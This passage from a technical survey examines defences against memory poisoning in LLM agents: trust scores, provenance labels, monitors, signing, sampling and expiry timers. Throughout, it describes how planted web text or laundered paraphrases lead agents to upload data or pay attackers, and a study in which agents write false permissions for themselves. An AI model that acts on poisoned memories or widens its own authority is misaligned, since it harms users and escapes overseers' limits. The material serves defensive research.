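Using the same model for the agent and the guard adds to the problem, because wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Asking the guard several times and averaging its answers does not solve this, because averaging reduces random variation but not errors the model makes every time. When Zhang and Li averaged ten answers instead of using one, the share of stored entries that were correct rose by one or two percentage points on two models and hardly changed on the other two.

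These results come from only two runs with small, old models, so other trust scores may not fail as badly. Gao and colleagues tested versions of both the study's defences. Moderating inputs and outputs lowered the share of harmful later answers from 62.55% to 30.82%, and scoring memories lowered it to 27.27%, with little loss of accuracy on harmless tasks. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that attackers can manipulate any score based on an entry's content, and would limit an entry's authority by its origin instead.

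### A trust score for each writer

Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory*, scores the writers instead of the entries. SuperLocalMemory is an open-source memory that several agents on one computer can share. Each agent starts with a trust score of 1.0, which rises or falls with its behaviour. If the score drops below 0.3, the software blocks the agent from writing and deleting entries. The update rule is

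new score = old score + δ / (1 + 0.01n)

Here n is the number of signals the agent has already received, and δ is the size of the new one. The reward for good behaviour is between 0.01 and 0.02. The penalty is 0.02 for a write that contradicts other entries, 0.025 for an abnormal burst of activity and 0.03 for flagged content. The division makes each signal count for less as the agent's history grows.

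A new agent is blocked only after it loses more than 0.7, which takes 27 bad signals in a row. It would take 24 if each signal subtracted the full 0.03, but each counts slightly less than the one before. If the agent's only offence is contradictory writes, blocking it takes about 42 signals.

An established agent is much harder to block. If it has a score of 1.0 and n earlier signals, blocking it takes roughly 0.26 × (100 + n) consecutive worst-case signals. That comes to 53 after 100 earlier signals and about 290 after 1,000.

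A single malicious incident therefore barely changes an agent's score. If the software flags the support agent's note about the diagnostics service, the score falls from 1.0 to 0.97 if the agent is new, or to about 0.997 if the agent has 1,000 earlier signals, and the agent's next write goes through as before. If the software doesn't flag the note, the score doesn't fall at all.

The score also measures the wrong party in this example, because the writer is the company's own agent, which was misled by a false page. Blocking it after 27 incidents would stop it from saving useful notes and deleting the bad ones. Scoring each writer makes more sense against a hijacked program that writes false entries in bulk.

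Bhardwaj's evaluation looks more encouraging, but it uses a different formula. Agents begin at 0.667, and the score is the average of a beta distribution, a standard way of estimating a rate from counts of good and bad events. After 200 operations, honest agents averaged 0.946 and a malicious one scored 0.048. Another agent, which behaved well for 100 operations and then began writing false entries, ended at 0.249, just under the blocking threshold of 0.3. These results show that a score can separate agents with long records of very different behaviour, but they don't test the update rule above or show how much damage the malicious agents did before their scores fell below the threshold. A later paper on the same software, *SuperLocalMemory V3.3* (2026), describes the original method as the beta-distribution version, so it isn't clear which formula users get.

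### What screening costs when nobody is attacking

Most of what an agent reads and writes is harmless, and a gate should let it through. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the drawbacks of four defences on harmless traffic. The experiment used the first 150 turns of each of five long conversations, with 255 questions about them, and repeated every condition three times. The agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Mem0 as its memory.

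Three of the defences screened each turn before Mem0 extracted anything from it: a filter for eight text patterns, a check that the turn came from the user, and a model that labelled the turn as suspicious or harmless. The fourth ran when the agent answered a question. It used the model to check whether each of the ten retrieved memories should be trusted, and withheld any that failed.

| Defence | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | False alarms |
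|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | +0.7 points | 0% | None |
| Origin check | +0.8 points | 0% | None |
| Model screening each turn | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Model filtering retrieved memories | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories judged |
| All four | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories judged |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a loss of one or two points. The gains in accuracy are probably not real benefits. Blocking one turn changes which memories Mem0 extracts from later turns, and accuracy on one conversation moved by up to nine points even with defences that blocked nothing.

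The filter on retrieved memories also interfered more often than the accuracy figures showed. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of the questions, although it rejected only 2.2% of the memories it judged. Each question involves ten memories, and the filter judged a memory again every time the agent retrieved it, so it could repeat the same mistake. On average, it withheld each rejected memory 2.4 times.

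An outside annotator then examined 50 of these rejections, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases. Only two had any justification in the content of the memory. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, but the filter turned a right answer into a wrong one in only three of those cases. The agent usually had enough other information, or would have answered wrongly anyway. A support agent with only one note about an error code would have less other information to use if the filter rejected that note.

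Bhowmik measured this low overhead using mild defences on easy material. The conversations were everyday chat between two people, with few of the instructions and technical claims common in support tickets. The origin check could not have blocked anything, because the data did not record where turns came from and the software treated them all as the user's. Bhowmik ran no attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how much protection the defences would provide for the 4.5% of extra tokens.

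Stricter screening can interfere far more with legitimate use. ConsistencyGate refused 42% of correct facts on one set of conversations. Bhowmik also cites a test of prompt-injection defences in which a detector's false alarms reduced GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

In an earlier version of the study, Bhowmik reported that the filter on retrieved memories reduced accuracy by 4.4 points, but the filtered agent had run on a different model from the unfiltered one, and the change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points. Bhowmik suggests that the filter would make fewer mistakes if it could see the user's question and the turn each memory came from. That would use more tokens, and Bhowmik has not tested it.

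## Limiting what a memory may do by where it came from

Provenance rules use a record of where each memory came from to limit what the agent may do with it. A filter that reads the support agent's note usually can't tell whether the diagnostics service is really approved, but it is much easier to establish that the claim came from a web page. A stranger's web page has no authority to decide where a company sends its customers' logs, so the agent may keep the note and mention it in an answer, but it may not upload anything because of it.

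There is also a mathematical reason not to rely on the text alone. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, consider a program that decides whether to allow an action by reading text, with no record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the chance that it allows the action when the relevant record is genuine, and p_A the chance when an attacker wrote the record. They proved that

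p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell the genuine text from the forged text, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If an attacker copies the format and typical contents of a real vendor's guide, the distance can be 0, and the program accepts forged guides as often as genuine ones. A reliable record of who wrote each guide would help in that case, but a more capable model would not.

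### What each source may authorise

In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) give each stored claim one of three labels. An authorised claim can serve as a fact about the user, a preference or an instruction. An attested claim records what a trusted source reported, but not what the user wants. An unendorsed claim is background only, and the agent needs the user's approval before taking a protected action based on it. The limits depend on the use as well as the source, so a calendar tool can establish that Tuesday afternoon is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then.

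A program outside the model has to enforce the label when the agent calls a tool, because showing the label to the model is not enough. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), Shub Argha of Arcade.dev tested a warning that stored context came from another agent. With the warning, one kind of contamination fell from 88.8% but still occurred in 33.3% of cases.

### How rewriting erases the source

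The support agent left out the source when it reworded the web page in its note. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as an unapproved upgrade in authority. The memory keeps the part that can trigger an action, such as an address, but now looks like part of the user's history or a confirmed procedure.

Zhan and colleagues measured how often claims gain authority when a system stores them in memory. They built 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim and led to the same later task, but in one the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from a source that could not authorise the task. They tested seven models with each of seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most of them based on software such as Mem0 and Letta. Some claims gained authority in 48 of the 49 combinations. The remaining combination stored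 none of the unauthorised claims.

On average, the systems upgraded 17.8% of the unauthorised claims, preserved the limits on 8.2% and left out the rest. Claims that reached memory therefore lost their limits about two times in three. When Zhan and colleagues made the models keep the claim and told them to record who said it, along with any uncertainty and any endorsement, the rate fell to about one in eight.

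Another test used a complete system in which a model identified the message behind each stored claim and a fixed rule labelled the claim according to that message's role. With labels, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to 0.0%, while success on legitimate tasks barely changed, from 39.7% to 40.0%. Both success rates were low partly because they include claims that never reached memory. The test assumed that the system knew which messages really came from the user.

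That assumption can fail in current products. Fei and colleagues examined 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and every time the software inserted the model's summary as a user message. Some security programs read the latest user message to decide what the agent may do, so they can mistake the summary for the user's own words. In one test, the user gave a landlord's account number, an attacker's notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another, while permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed it.

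Fei and colleagues therefore give the security program an authenticated copy of the user's messages and leave the summary to the agent. In 40 test episodes in which the agent read the summary, no attack succeeded. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's action reviewer so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. This fix is simpler, but Fei and colleagues found that their own version of it accepted old user messages that an attacker replayed through a file the agent could write, such as a memory file.

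### The lowest authority of the inputs

A simple rule prevents rewriting from adding authority. If the agent makes an entry m from the inputs x₁ to xₙ, and a stands for authority, then

a(m) = min{a(x₁), …, a(xₙ)}

The support agent's note came partly from a web page, so it has only a web page's authority, however the agent words it. If the agent later combines the note with the company handbook to write a procedure for sync failures, the procedure also has only a web page's authority, even if most of its steps come from the handbook. The same applies to a record of a successful upload that the agent made because of the note. Ding and colleagues call this authority monotonicity.

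Deciding what counts as an input is difficult. The model had the ticket, the handbook and the web page in its context window when it wrote its notes, and any of them could have influenced any note. The safest method gives every note from that session the authority of the least trusted text in the window. Zhan and colleagues use this method as one of their baselines and call it the "conservative join". A correct note from the handbook would then have no more authority than a web page the agent opened in the same session. Labelling each claim separately avoids this, but a program must then identify which text each claim came from, and an attacker may be able to mislead that program.

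### Louck's origin-bound design

Louck enforces these limits with a monitor, a program outside the model that controls memory writes, retrieval and the agent's actions. For each entry, the monitor records the content, its origin, where it applies, when it was written and how it may be used. The origin is the user, a trusted tool, the agent itself or an untrusted outside source. The monitor determines the origin from the channel the text arrived through, so labelling a page an official company notice does not give it authority.

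When the agent tries to upload a log, the monitor checks whether an untrusted entry suggested the destination. In the support example one did, so the upload can go ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the address or the user approves this particular upload. The trusted sources could be the company's list of approved services and a separately run contracts register. The user's approval works once and covers only the exact tool and address.

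An attacker could try to get around the rule by having a trusted tool repeat the address. But if the agent sends the address to the company's ticket system and gets it back, the monitor still treats the result as untrusted because the input was untrusted. Planting the claim on ten websites does not help either, because none of them is a trusted source.

Louck checked the logic with a program that explores every possible state of a small model with three memory slots, up to two sessions and a threshold of two trusted sources. None of the model's 3,270 reachable states allowed an untrusted entry to cause a consequential action without the required confirmation. When permission depended on an entry's content or on an erasable record of its sources, the program found a successful attack in which the agent stores untrusted text, paraphrases it and acts on it. Louck also proved by machine that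 no single step can break the safety condition, and argued by hand that the result therefore holds for any number of entries and sessions.

The proof assumes that the monitor labels every channel correctly and that the attacker cannot break the cryptography or control the user's approvals. It does not show whether a company can meet these conditions.

Louck then compared the design with versions of four alternatives on eight models. In the table, laundered attacks disguise the origin through paraphrasing, a trusted tool or repeated claims.

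| Defence | Direct attacks that worked | Laundered attacks that worked | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of which entries came from which | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
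| Louck's design | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The design also stopped every attack when the agent worked over several turns and when it used Mem0. Without the design, 61.7% of attacks had succeeded over several turns and 50.0% had succeeded with Mem0. Although Mem0 rewrites what it stores, the labels survived because the monitor kept its own record.

The experiments supplied correct labels, so these zeros follow almost directly from the rule. They show that the program applies its rule consistently, but they don't measure how often a company would label its channels correctly. A real monitor must also determine which entry supplied the address in an upload. Some of Louck's supporting tests did this by matching text, which an attacker could evade by disguising the value.

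The last column of the table shows the burden on the user. When two trusted sources aren't available, the monitor prompts the user for approval, and Louck did not measure how often this would happen. Testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Users might take more care if the request showed the exact address and that it came from a web page, but a tired support worker could still approve it.

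Louck's rule covers the agent's actions but not its advice. The agent could still tell a customer about the false diagnostics service, and the customer could upload the logs without going through the monitor.

### Signed entries

A cryptographic signature can protect the record of who wrote an entry. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) adds a code to each entry, computed from its content, session and time with a secret key on the server. At retrieval, the software ignores any entry without a valid code. In 15 scenarios about company policies, this reduced the success rate of attacks that inserted entries directly into the database from 93–100% to zero.

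The false diagnostics note would pass this check, because the company's own agent wrote it through the normal route and the server signed it. Signed false entries still succeeded in 93% to 100% of cases.

Sharma therefore adds a defence that limits the influence of any one entry. The software retrieves m entries, draws a random sample of k from them and asks the model to answer using only that sample. It repeats this several times, and a second model classifies each answer as correct, malicious or neither. The most common verdict decides which answer the user gets. If t of the retrieved entries are false, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

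p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k entries from m. With 20 entries, samples of five and one false entry, p is 75%. The false entry can win only if it appears in at least three of the five samples, which happens 10.4% of the time. Sharma observed a success rate of 8.0%. When the agent itself wrote the false entry after an attacker's queries, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

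The limit rises to 40.2% with two false entries and 68.4% with three, so the defence works only if something else restricts how many an attacker can plant. It also needs ten model calls per question instead of one. Accuracy on harmless questions was 85%, compared with 90% without the sampling.

Random sampling can leave out true entries as well as false ones. If the support agent has a single genuine note about a new error code among 20 retrieved entries, three quarters of the samples will miss it. The second model must also recognise a false answer. Each of Sharma's scenarios had a known correct answer and a known false one, but a company facing a new error code would have neither.

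### Origin as part of a score

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, use provenance to help decide which entries to keep. They designed their system, Curator, for agents that run on small devices, where memory and energy are scarce. Curator scores an entry as

ρ = (V − λH) / b

V is the entry's expected usefulness, H is its expected harm, λ is the weight given to harm, and b is the entry's size in bytes. The harm term includes a provenance risk, which depends on whether the entry came from the agent, another agent or an outside source, how often it has reinforced itself across sessions, and how much it resembles an injected instruction.

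The main experiments used models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and planted between two and fifteen poisoned entries. With the provenance term, no attack succeeded at any of these numbers. Without it, attacks succeeded 75% of the time with four poisoned entries, because the attacker had written the entries to look useful and Curator gave them high values. When the attacker forged the entries' origin to make them appear to be the agent's own, the success rate reached 30% with fifteen entries.

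Wu and colleagues also ran the system on two robot arms and a hub that shared what they learned over a wireless link. With the 3-billion-parameter model, attacks passing from one device to another succeeded 3% of the time with the provenance check and 64% without it.

These results don't isolate the effect of origin, because the provenance risk also depends on an entry's wording. Curator admits a useful entry from another agent if it doesn't resemble an instruction. A plausible false fact from another agent would look much the same, so it could succeed more often than the attacks in the experiment. The forged-origin result is also relevant to laundering, because an attacker may not need to forge an origin if the agent paraphrases a web page and the software labels the paraphrase as the agent's own.

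### When the trusted source is wrong

An origin label records how much authority a source has, but a source with authority can still be wrong. For example, the company's list of approved services might contain an old address that someone else has since bought, and the support agent would still be allowed to send logs there.

Louck tested attacks in which the attacker controls some of the sources that confirm a value. When the monitor required two confirming sources, attacks with one compromised source failed, but 67% of attacks with two independent compromised sources got through. Requiring three sources stopped these attacks. Attacks using two compromised sources run by the same organisation also failed, because the monitor counted them as one source. A simpler monitor that counted them separately let 67% through.

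This protection does not cover an attacker who takes over a trusted tool and makes it supply a false address directly. Louck's published procedure requires confirmation only if an untrusted entry suggested the value, so the monitor would allow the upload. Louck acknowledges that a fully compromised trusted tool is the main remaining risk. A stricter policy could require two sources for every upload to a new address, wherever the address came from, but this would cause more interruptions.

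### Notes that turn into permissions

An agent can also give itself false authority without an attacker. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, give the example of a buyer who may spend up to $6,000 with a caterer on lunches and coffee. A manager later limits the spending to lunches. An accounting record then lists the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments", and the agent updates the stored permission to match. When someone asks for $6,000 of refreshments, the agent places the order.

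Cerruti and colleagues tested seven models as memory writers in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. When the models updated structured memory session by session, they recorded false permissions for up to 45.4% of unauthorised requests. Once a false permission was in memory, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. Replacing it with the correct permission reduced this to one case in 390, so the false memory was the cause.

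Sometimes the writer treated the agent's own activity log as a source of permissions. The researchers added a line about each decision to the history and let the writer update its memory from that history. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with 4 when the added lines had no relevant content. Unauthorised actions rose by less than three percentage points. The loss of real permissions had a larger effect, with legitimate actions falling 14.3 points below the comparison group.

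Cerruti and colleagues also tried a strict provenance rule, which kept a permission only if every source it cited came from somebody entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, and to 28% in finance. The rule deleted genuine permissions because their records also cited a colleague. The lowest-authority rule causes such losses when a system applies it to whole records instead of individual claims.

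The rule also missed some false permissions. A record can correctly name the manager who approved a purchase but omit a later restriction, so its content is wrong even though its origin is valid. Cerruti and colleagues tried having ordinary software maintain the permissions while the model only extracted each change from the history. This reduced unauthorised actions to 9.3% but also reduced legitimate ones to 68.6%, because the model still missed changes. A company would probably do better to have managers enter permissions directly into an access system that the agent can read but not edit.

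### Separate memories for users and projects

Ding and colleagues distinguish an entry's provenance label, which limits what the entry can do, from its scope, which limits where the agent can use it. Both are needed because a true and properly authorised entry about one customer can still leak private information to another. They propose that rewriting an entry should never widen its scope. The agent could then use a note based on one customer's ticket only for that customer, even after merging it with general advice.

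Separate stores also prevent one user's poisoned entries from reaching other users, as happens in the MINJA attack, but only if the agent and its tools cannot cross between stores. Cisco's malicious package, for example, overwrote Claude Code's notes for every project on the machine.

Keeping customers' memories completely separate would defeat the purpose of the support agent's memory, which is to use a fix from one ticket on the next customer's problem. The company could instead keep each customer's details separate and share only general fixes that an employee has approved. The employee would have far fewer entries to check, but a false fix approved by mistake would reach every customer. GitHub similarly restricts who can cause its coding agent to store a fact about a repository. The AAIF describes an approach from the company Terzo in which each agent publishes a limited summary of its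 decisions and current state instead of giving other agents access to its whole database.

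## Putting a time limit on learned trust

If a screening program wrongly accepts the support agent's note about the diagnostics service, nothing prompts the program to check it again. If an employee approves the note by mistake, it gains authority it shouldn't have. Either way, the note could stay in memory for years. An expiry timer would end its use after, say, 28 days, even if nobody noticed the mistake.

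A filter has to judge whether a claim is suspicious, and a provenance rule needs an accurate record of where the claim came from. A timer needs only a clock and the date of the entry. In the memory cycle, the retrieval step would search only the part of the store S′ that is younger than some limit L:

S′(L) = {m ∈ S′ : age of m < L}

The agent may trust these entries as much as before, but only until they expire. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Memory Needs a Garbage Collector*, calls this a useful backstop because a poisoned memory can't last past its timer. It also calls timers a blunt instrument because they limit the age of bad entries without identifying them.

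### Leases

Computer scientists used time limits in a similar way in the 1980s. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) deals with computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A local copy saves time but goes out of date if somebody changes the original.

A lease is a server's promise that nobody will change a file for a fixed term without the leaseholder's approval. In one example, a workstation gets a ten-second lease on a program. If it needs the program again five seconds later, it uses its own copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it must check with the server before using that copy. Anyone installing a new version has to wait until every leaseholder approves or the leases run out.

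The time limit is most useful when something breaks. If a workstation stops responding, the server can't get its approval for a change and may be unable to detect whether the machine or the network has failed. Either way, the lease expires within ten seconds and the change can then go ahead. Similarly, a company may not know which notes in a poisoned memory are false, but with a working 28-day timer it knows that the agent has stopped using every note older than 28 days.

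Using file-access data from the V system, Gray and Cheriton estimated that a ten-second lease would cut the traffic needed to keep copies up to date to a tenth of what it would be if workstations checked every time. Total server traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. They also suggested setting the term separately for each file, with a term of zero for files that many people keep changing.

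A lease guarantees that the copy stays correct for the whole term, but nobody guarantees a claim that an agent remembers from a web page. Memory timers are closer to the time-to-live in the internet's domain name system, which Gray and Cheriton contrast with leases. A name server sets how long other computers keep an address, but the address can change in that time, so another mechanism has to catch the resulting errors.

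Leases also depend on an honest server. Gray and Cheriton's guarantee excludes certain Byzantine failures, in which part of a system behaves arbitrarily and may give out false information. A workstation gets the right file when it checks an expired copy, but the support agent would get the same false claim if it went back to the attacker's page after 28 days.

### Fixed, graded and decaying limits

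The simplest design deletes every entry at the same age. *Designing lifecycle policies for AgentCore memory*, from Amazon Web Services, describes a program that runs every night and deletes entries created more than a set number of days ago, 90 by default. This is easy to audit, because one search for older entries shows whether the program is working. The rule relies on a creation date that the agent can't change, such as one recorded by the memory service.

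A graded design sets different time limits for different kinds of memory entry. AWS's suggested limits appear below beside those from a blog post, *Your Agent's Memory Should Expire by Default*, which applies the idea of leases to agent memory.

| Kind of entry | AWS | Blog post |
|---|---|---|
| State of the current task | – | Minutes to hours |
| Summaries and observations of past work | 30 to 60 days | Days to weeks |
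| User preferences | 6 to 12 months | Longer, with review |
| Facts about systems from outside sources | 6 to 12 months | Short, until somebody confirms them |
| Procedures | Possibly no limit | – |

AWS bases its limits on how long each kind of information stays useful. That makes sense for clearing out stale entries but can be risky if an attacker wrote the entry. Procedures get the most lenient limits, although they affect the agent's behaviour most directly. The note about the diagnostics service would count as a fact and could last a year. Under the blog post's approach, it would get a short lease because it came from outside.

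A designer worried about poisoning would also consider what an entry can authorise when setting its time limit. A note about where to send customers' logs can do far more damage than one about how to greet them. If each harmful use of one entry does ten times as much damage as each harmful use of another, and the agent uses both equally often, the first needs a limit one tenth as long to keep the expected damage the same. Provenance labels could help set these limits, and an entry would still expire if its label was wrong.

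The third design, trust decay, lowers an entry's trust score gradually. If an entry starts with a score of T₀ and loses half of it every H days, its score after t days is

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/H)

The software stops using the entry when the score falls below a cut-off θ. Setting T(t) equal to θ and solving for t gives the entry's lifetime:

lifetime = H × log₂(T₀/θ)

With a half-life of 30 days, the lifetimes are:

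| Starting score | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 0.8 | 20 days | 50 days |
| 0.6 | 8 days | 38 days |

Since no score can exceed 1.0, decay with a cut-off also sets a maximum lifetime. But the entries that looked most convincing at the start last longest, including any poison that earned the top score. An honest note with a score of 0.8 would disappear after 20 days, leaving a false one with a score of 1.0 unopposed for another ten. In the health-record study's second run, everything the gate stored had a score of 1.0, whether honest or poisoned, so decay would have removed them all at the same age, exactly as a fixed timer would.

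Without a cut-off, decay sets no time limit. Mem0's *Memory Decay* describes an optional feature that multiplies an entry's search ranking by a factor based on how recently and how often searches have returned it. The factor can reach 1.5 and never falls below 0.3, however old the entry gets. A false note about a rare error code may be the only match for a search, so the agent would still retrieve it despite its lower ranking.

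Decay has a clearer justification for software than for notes. Time without maintenance is a warning sign for software, because security flaws go unfixed and the other software it depends on changes, whereas the false note about the diagnostics service was false from the start. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies decay to skills that agents install from public marketplaces. A skill's trust score halves about every 69 days unless its developer updates it, so a skill with a perfect score would drop out of the highest of four trust levels after 29 days.

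### How much harm a timer prevents

A simple model shows what a timer can and can't do once a poisoned entry is in memory. Suppose relevant tasks arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, and the entry causes harm in each with probability p. If the entry lasts L days, then

expected number of harms = r × p × L

chance of at least one harm = 1 − e^(−r × p × L)

The model assumes that tasks are independent and that nobody discovers the problem. The table assumes one relevant task every two days on average. The 50% chance of harm is close to the 56% implied by Claude Sonnet 4.6's retrieval and use rates for false instructions about actions. The 6% chance is roughly how often a stored false fact affected a later session on OpenClaw in MPBench.

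| Time limit | Expected harms, p = 50% | At least one harm, p = 50% | Expected harms, p = 6% | At least one harm, p = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.25 | 22% | 0.03 | 3% |
| 7 days | 1.75 | 83% | 0.21 | 19% |
| 28 days | 7 | 99.9% | 0.84 | 57% |
| 90 days | 22.5 | Almost 100% | 2.7 | 93% |

With a 50% chance of harm per task, shortening the limit from 28 days to 7 prevents three quarters of the expected harms, but the chance of at least one harm falls only from 99.9% to 83%. The shorter limit is far better at preventing repeated harms than at preventing the first, which occurs after four days on average.

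The limit would have to be about ten hours to bring the chance of any harm below 10%. A legitimate note with the same limit would have only a 19% chance of being useful even once, so the agent would gain little from having a memory.

A time limit does more to prevent the first harm if the agent is already cautious. With a 6% chance of harm per task, shortening the limit from 28 days to 7 cuts the chance of any harm from 57% to 19%. Time limits therefore work better alongside other defences than as a replacement for them.

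How much a timer helps also depends on the kind of harm. If the false note makes an agent leak a different customer's logs each time, stopping it after two leaks instead of seven protects five customers. But a note that makes a purchasing agent send one large payment to the wrong account may cause most of the damage before any practical limit expires.

### Time limits in current products

GitHub originally set a fixed time limit for Copilot Memory, which lets its coding assistant keep facts about a repository, such as build commands and coding conventions. When GitHub opened the feature to all paying users as a preview, memories expired after 28 days. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (March 2026) still gave the same limit.

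By the end of May, GitHub's *Copilot Memory* documentation described a different rule. Copilot now deletes an entry after 28 days without use, and the timer may restart whenever Copilot successfully validates and uses the entry. The new rule keeps useful facts that the old one would have deleted. It also removes the guarantee that a poisoned entry will be gone after 28 days, although to last longer, a false fact about a repository would have to keep passing Copilot's check against the code. GitHub says the timer is meant to stop stale information from lingering, and doesn't present it as a defence against attackers.

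Other memory products have no time limit unless a developer sets one. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, entries never expire by default. A developer can give an entry an expiry date, after which searches leave it out, but it stays in storage, where a program can still fetch it by its identifier. Mem0 accepts only whole dates, so a limit of a few hours isn't possible. OpenSearch, a widely used open-source search engine, also keeps agent memories indefinitely by default. Its *Agentic memory retention* describes an experimental feature that lets developers set a maximum age for some types of memory, a maximum number of entries, or both.

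Memories in Google's Memory Bank don't expire by default either, though older versions of a changed memory expire after a year. Google Cloud's *Set up Memory Bank* explains that developers can set one limit for all memories or separate limits according to how a memory was created. Once a limit passes, the service stops returning the memory and deletes it. Separate limits could be useful against poisoning because an attacker's text is more likely to enter through conversations. For example, a developer could set a limit of a week for memories that a model extracts from conversations and a year for those that the company's own program writes directly.

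Amazon's service for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, stores raw events, such as the messages in a conversation, and extracts longer-lasting memories from them. Its timer applies to the raw events. According to AWS's *Memory*, developers must set an expiry period of 1 to 365 days for these events, though another AWS page gives a range of 7 to 365 days and a default of 90. The extracted memories have no built-in timer, which is why AWS published its nightly deletion program.

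AWS's *Use short-term memory* adds that deleting an event doesn't remove the information the service derived from it. The conversation that produced the false note could therefore be gone after 90 days while the note remained. The agent would still be using the note, but an investigator would have lost evidence of where it came from.

By default, the memory product from SurrealDB, a database company, sets different time limits for different kinds of facts. According to SurrealDB's *Caching and invalidation*, facts about the current context last seven days, after which an hourly check removes them from normal searches but keeps them as history. Facts that the software classes as knowledge or identity are exempt, and the claim about the diagnostics service could easily be classed as knowledge. AWS's *Best practices* similarly suggests 30 minutes to 24 hours for the context of a session but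 much longer, or no limit, for user preferences, even though false preferences are among the easiest things to plant in an agent's memory.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that uses trust decay. It keeps one agent running for weeks and records everything the agent does. Each fact has a confidence score with a default half-life of 30 days. The software calculates the reduced score each time it reads a fact and leaves the original record unchanged, so someone investigating an attack can still trace the fact to the session that created it. A product that deletes old entries loses that evidence unless it keeps a separate log.

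### What expiry costs

A timer removes true entries along with false ones. In an example from tianpan.co, a 30-day limit deletes a correct description of how a company releases its software but keeps a three-week-old note about a database that changed yesterday. For the support agent, the greatest loss would be knowledge about rare faults. If an error code comes up every three months, an agent with a 28-day memory has to solve it from scratch each time.

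The right limit is hard to choose even for one type of agent. AWS describes a separate score that falls with age and disuse. Its recommended settings mark an unused entry for merging or removal after about 7 days for a real-time support bot and about 90 days for an IT helpdesk agent. AWS bases the difference on support tickets closing within days, while patterns of IT incidents repeat with the seasons. An agent that handles file-syncing faults fits both descriptions. AWS also recommends asking the agent the same questions before and after each clean-up and having a language model score the answers, which would at least show when a limit is too short.

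Age is also a poor sign of falsehood. If attackers and honest sources add entries in the same proportions every month, and nobody removes the bad ones, old entries are no more likely to be poisoned than new ones. Older entries may even be more reliable, because people have had longer to notice mistakes. Age is a better sign that a true fact has gone out of date, which is the problem most of these timers were designed for. tianpan.co cites a study called STALE, in which most agents kept acting on outdated memories even when they had evidence against them.

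Expiry can help an attacker by removing correct entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, correct entries about the same patient helped protect the agent. If those entries expire, a new false one no longer has to compete with them. Decay could have the same effect without deleting anything. When two facts in Springdrift conflict, the software keeps the one with higher confidence. A true fact that started at 0.9 would decay to 0.225 after 60 days, so a new false one with a score of 0.5 would replace it if the software compares decayed scores.

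An agent must also relearn what it has lost, and each time it does so the write step is open to attack again. Gray and Cheriton's analysis of leases gives a way to estimate how often this happens. If tasks arrive at rate r and an entry lasts L days, each entry serves r × L tasks after the one in which the agent learned it. The share of tasks that require relearning is therefore

1 / (1 + r × L)

If a relevant ticket arrives every two days, the support agent has to relearn the fix on one ticket in 15 under a 28-day limit, or one in 4.5 under a 7-day limit. Suppose that each time it learns the fix, it has a 2% chance of storing a poisoned note, and that such a note causes harm on half of the later tickets. The table shows the results over a year. The third and fourth columns are for a risk that stays the same all year, and the last is for a hostile page that is online only when the agent first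 looks.

| Time limit | Times the agent learns the fix | Chance of storing poison at least once, lasting risk | Expected harms, lasting risk | Expected harms, page soon gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 28 days | 12 | 22% | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 7 days | 41 | 56% | 1.4 | 0.04 |

If the hostile page stays up, the 28-day limit barely reduces the expected harm. It replaces a small chance of a year-long problem with a much larger chance of several short ones. If the page disappears, the limit prevents more than 90% of the expected harm, because the agent learns the right answer next time.

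In practice, the risk would probably lie in between. A false email arrives once, while a troubleshooting page may stay online for years. The company can reduce this risk by making the agent relearn from a better source, such as the company's handbook, instead of searching the web again.

### Evidence for expiry

These calculations depend on assumed rates. An experiment on expiry would need to run the same attack on the same agent with and without a timer, for long enough in simulated time that entries expire and the agent relearns them. It would also need to count harmful actions, correct answers lost and new poisoned entries.

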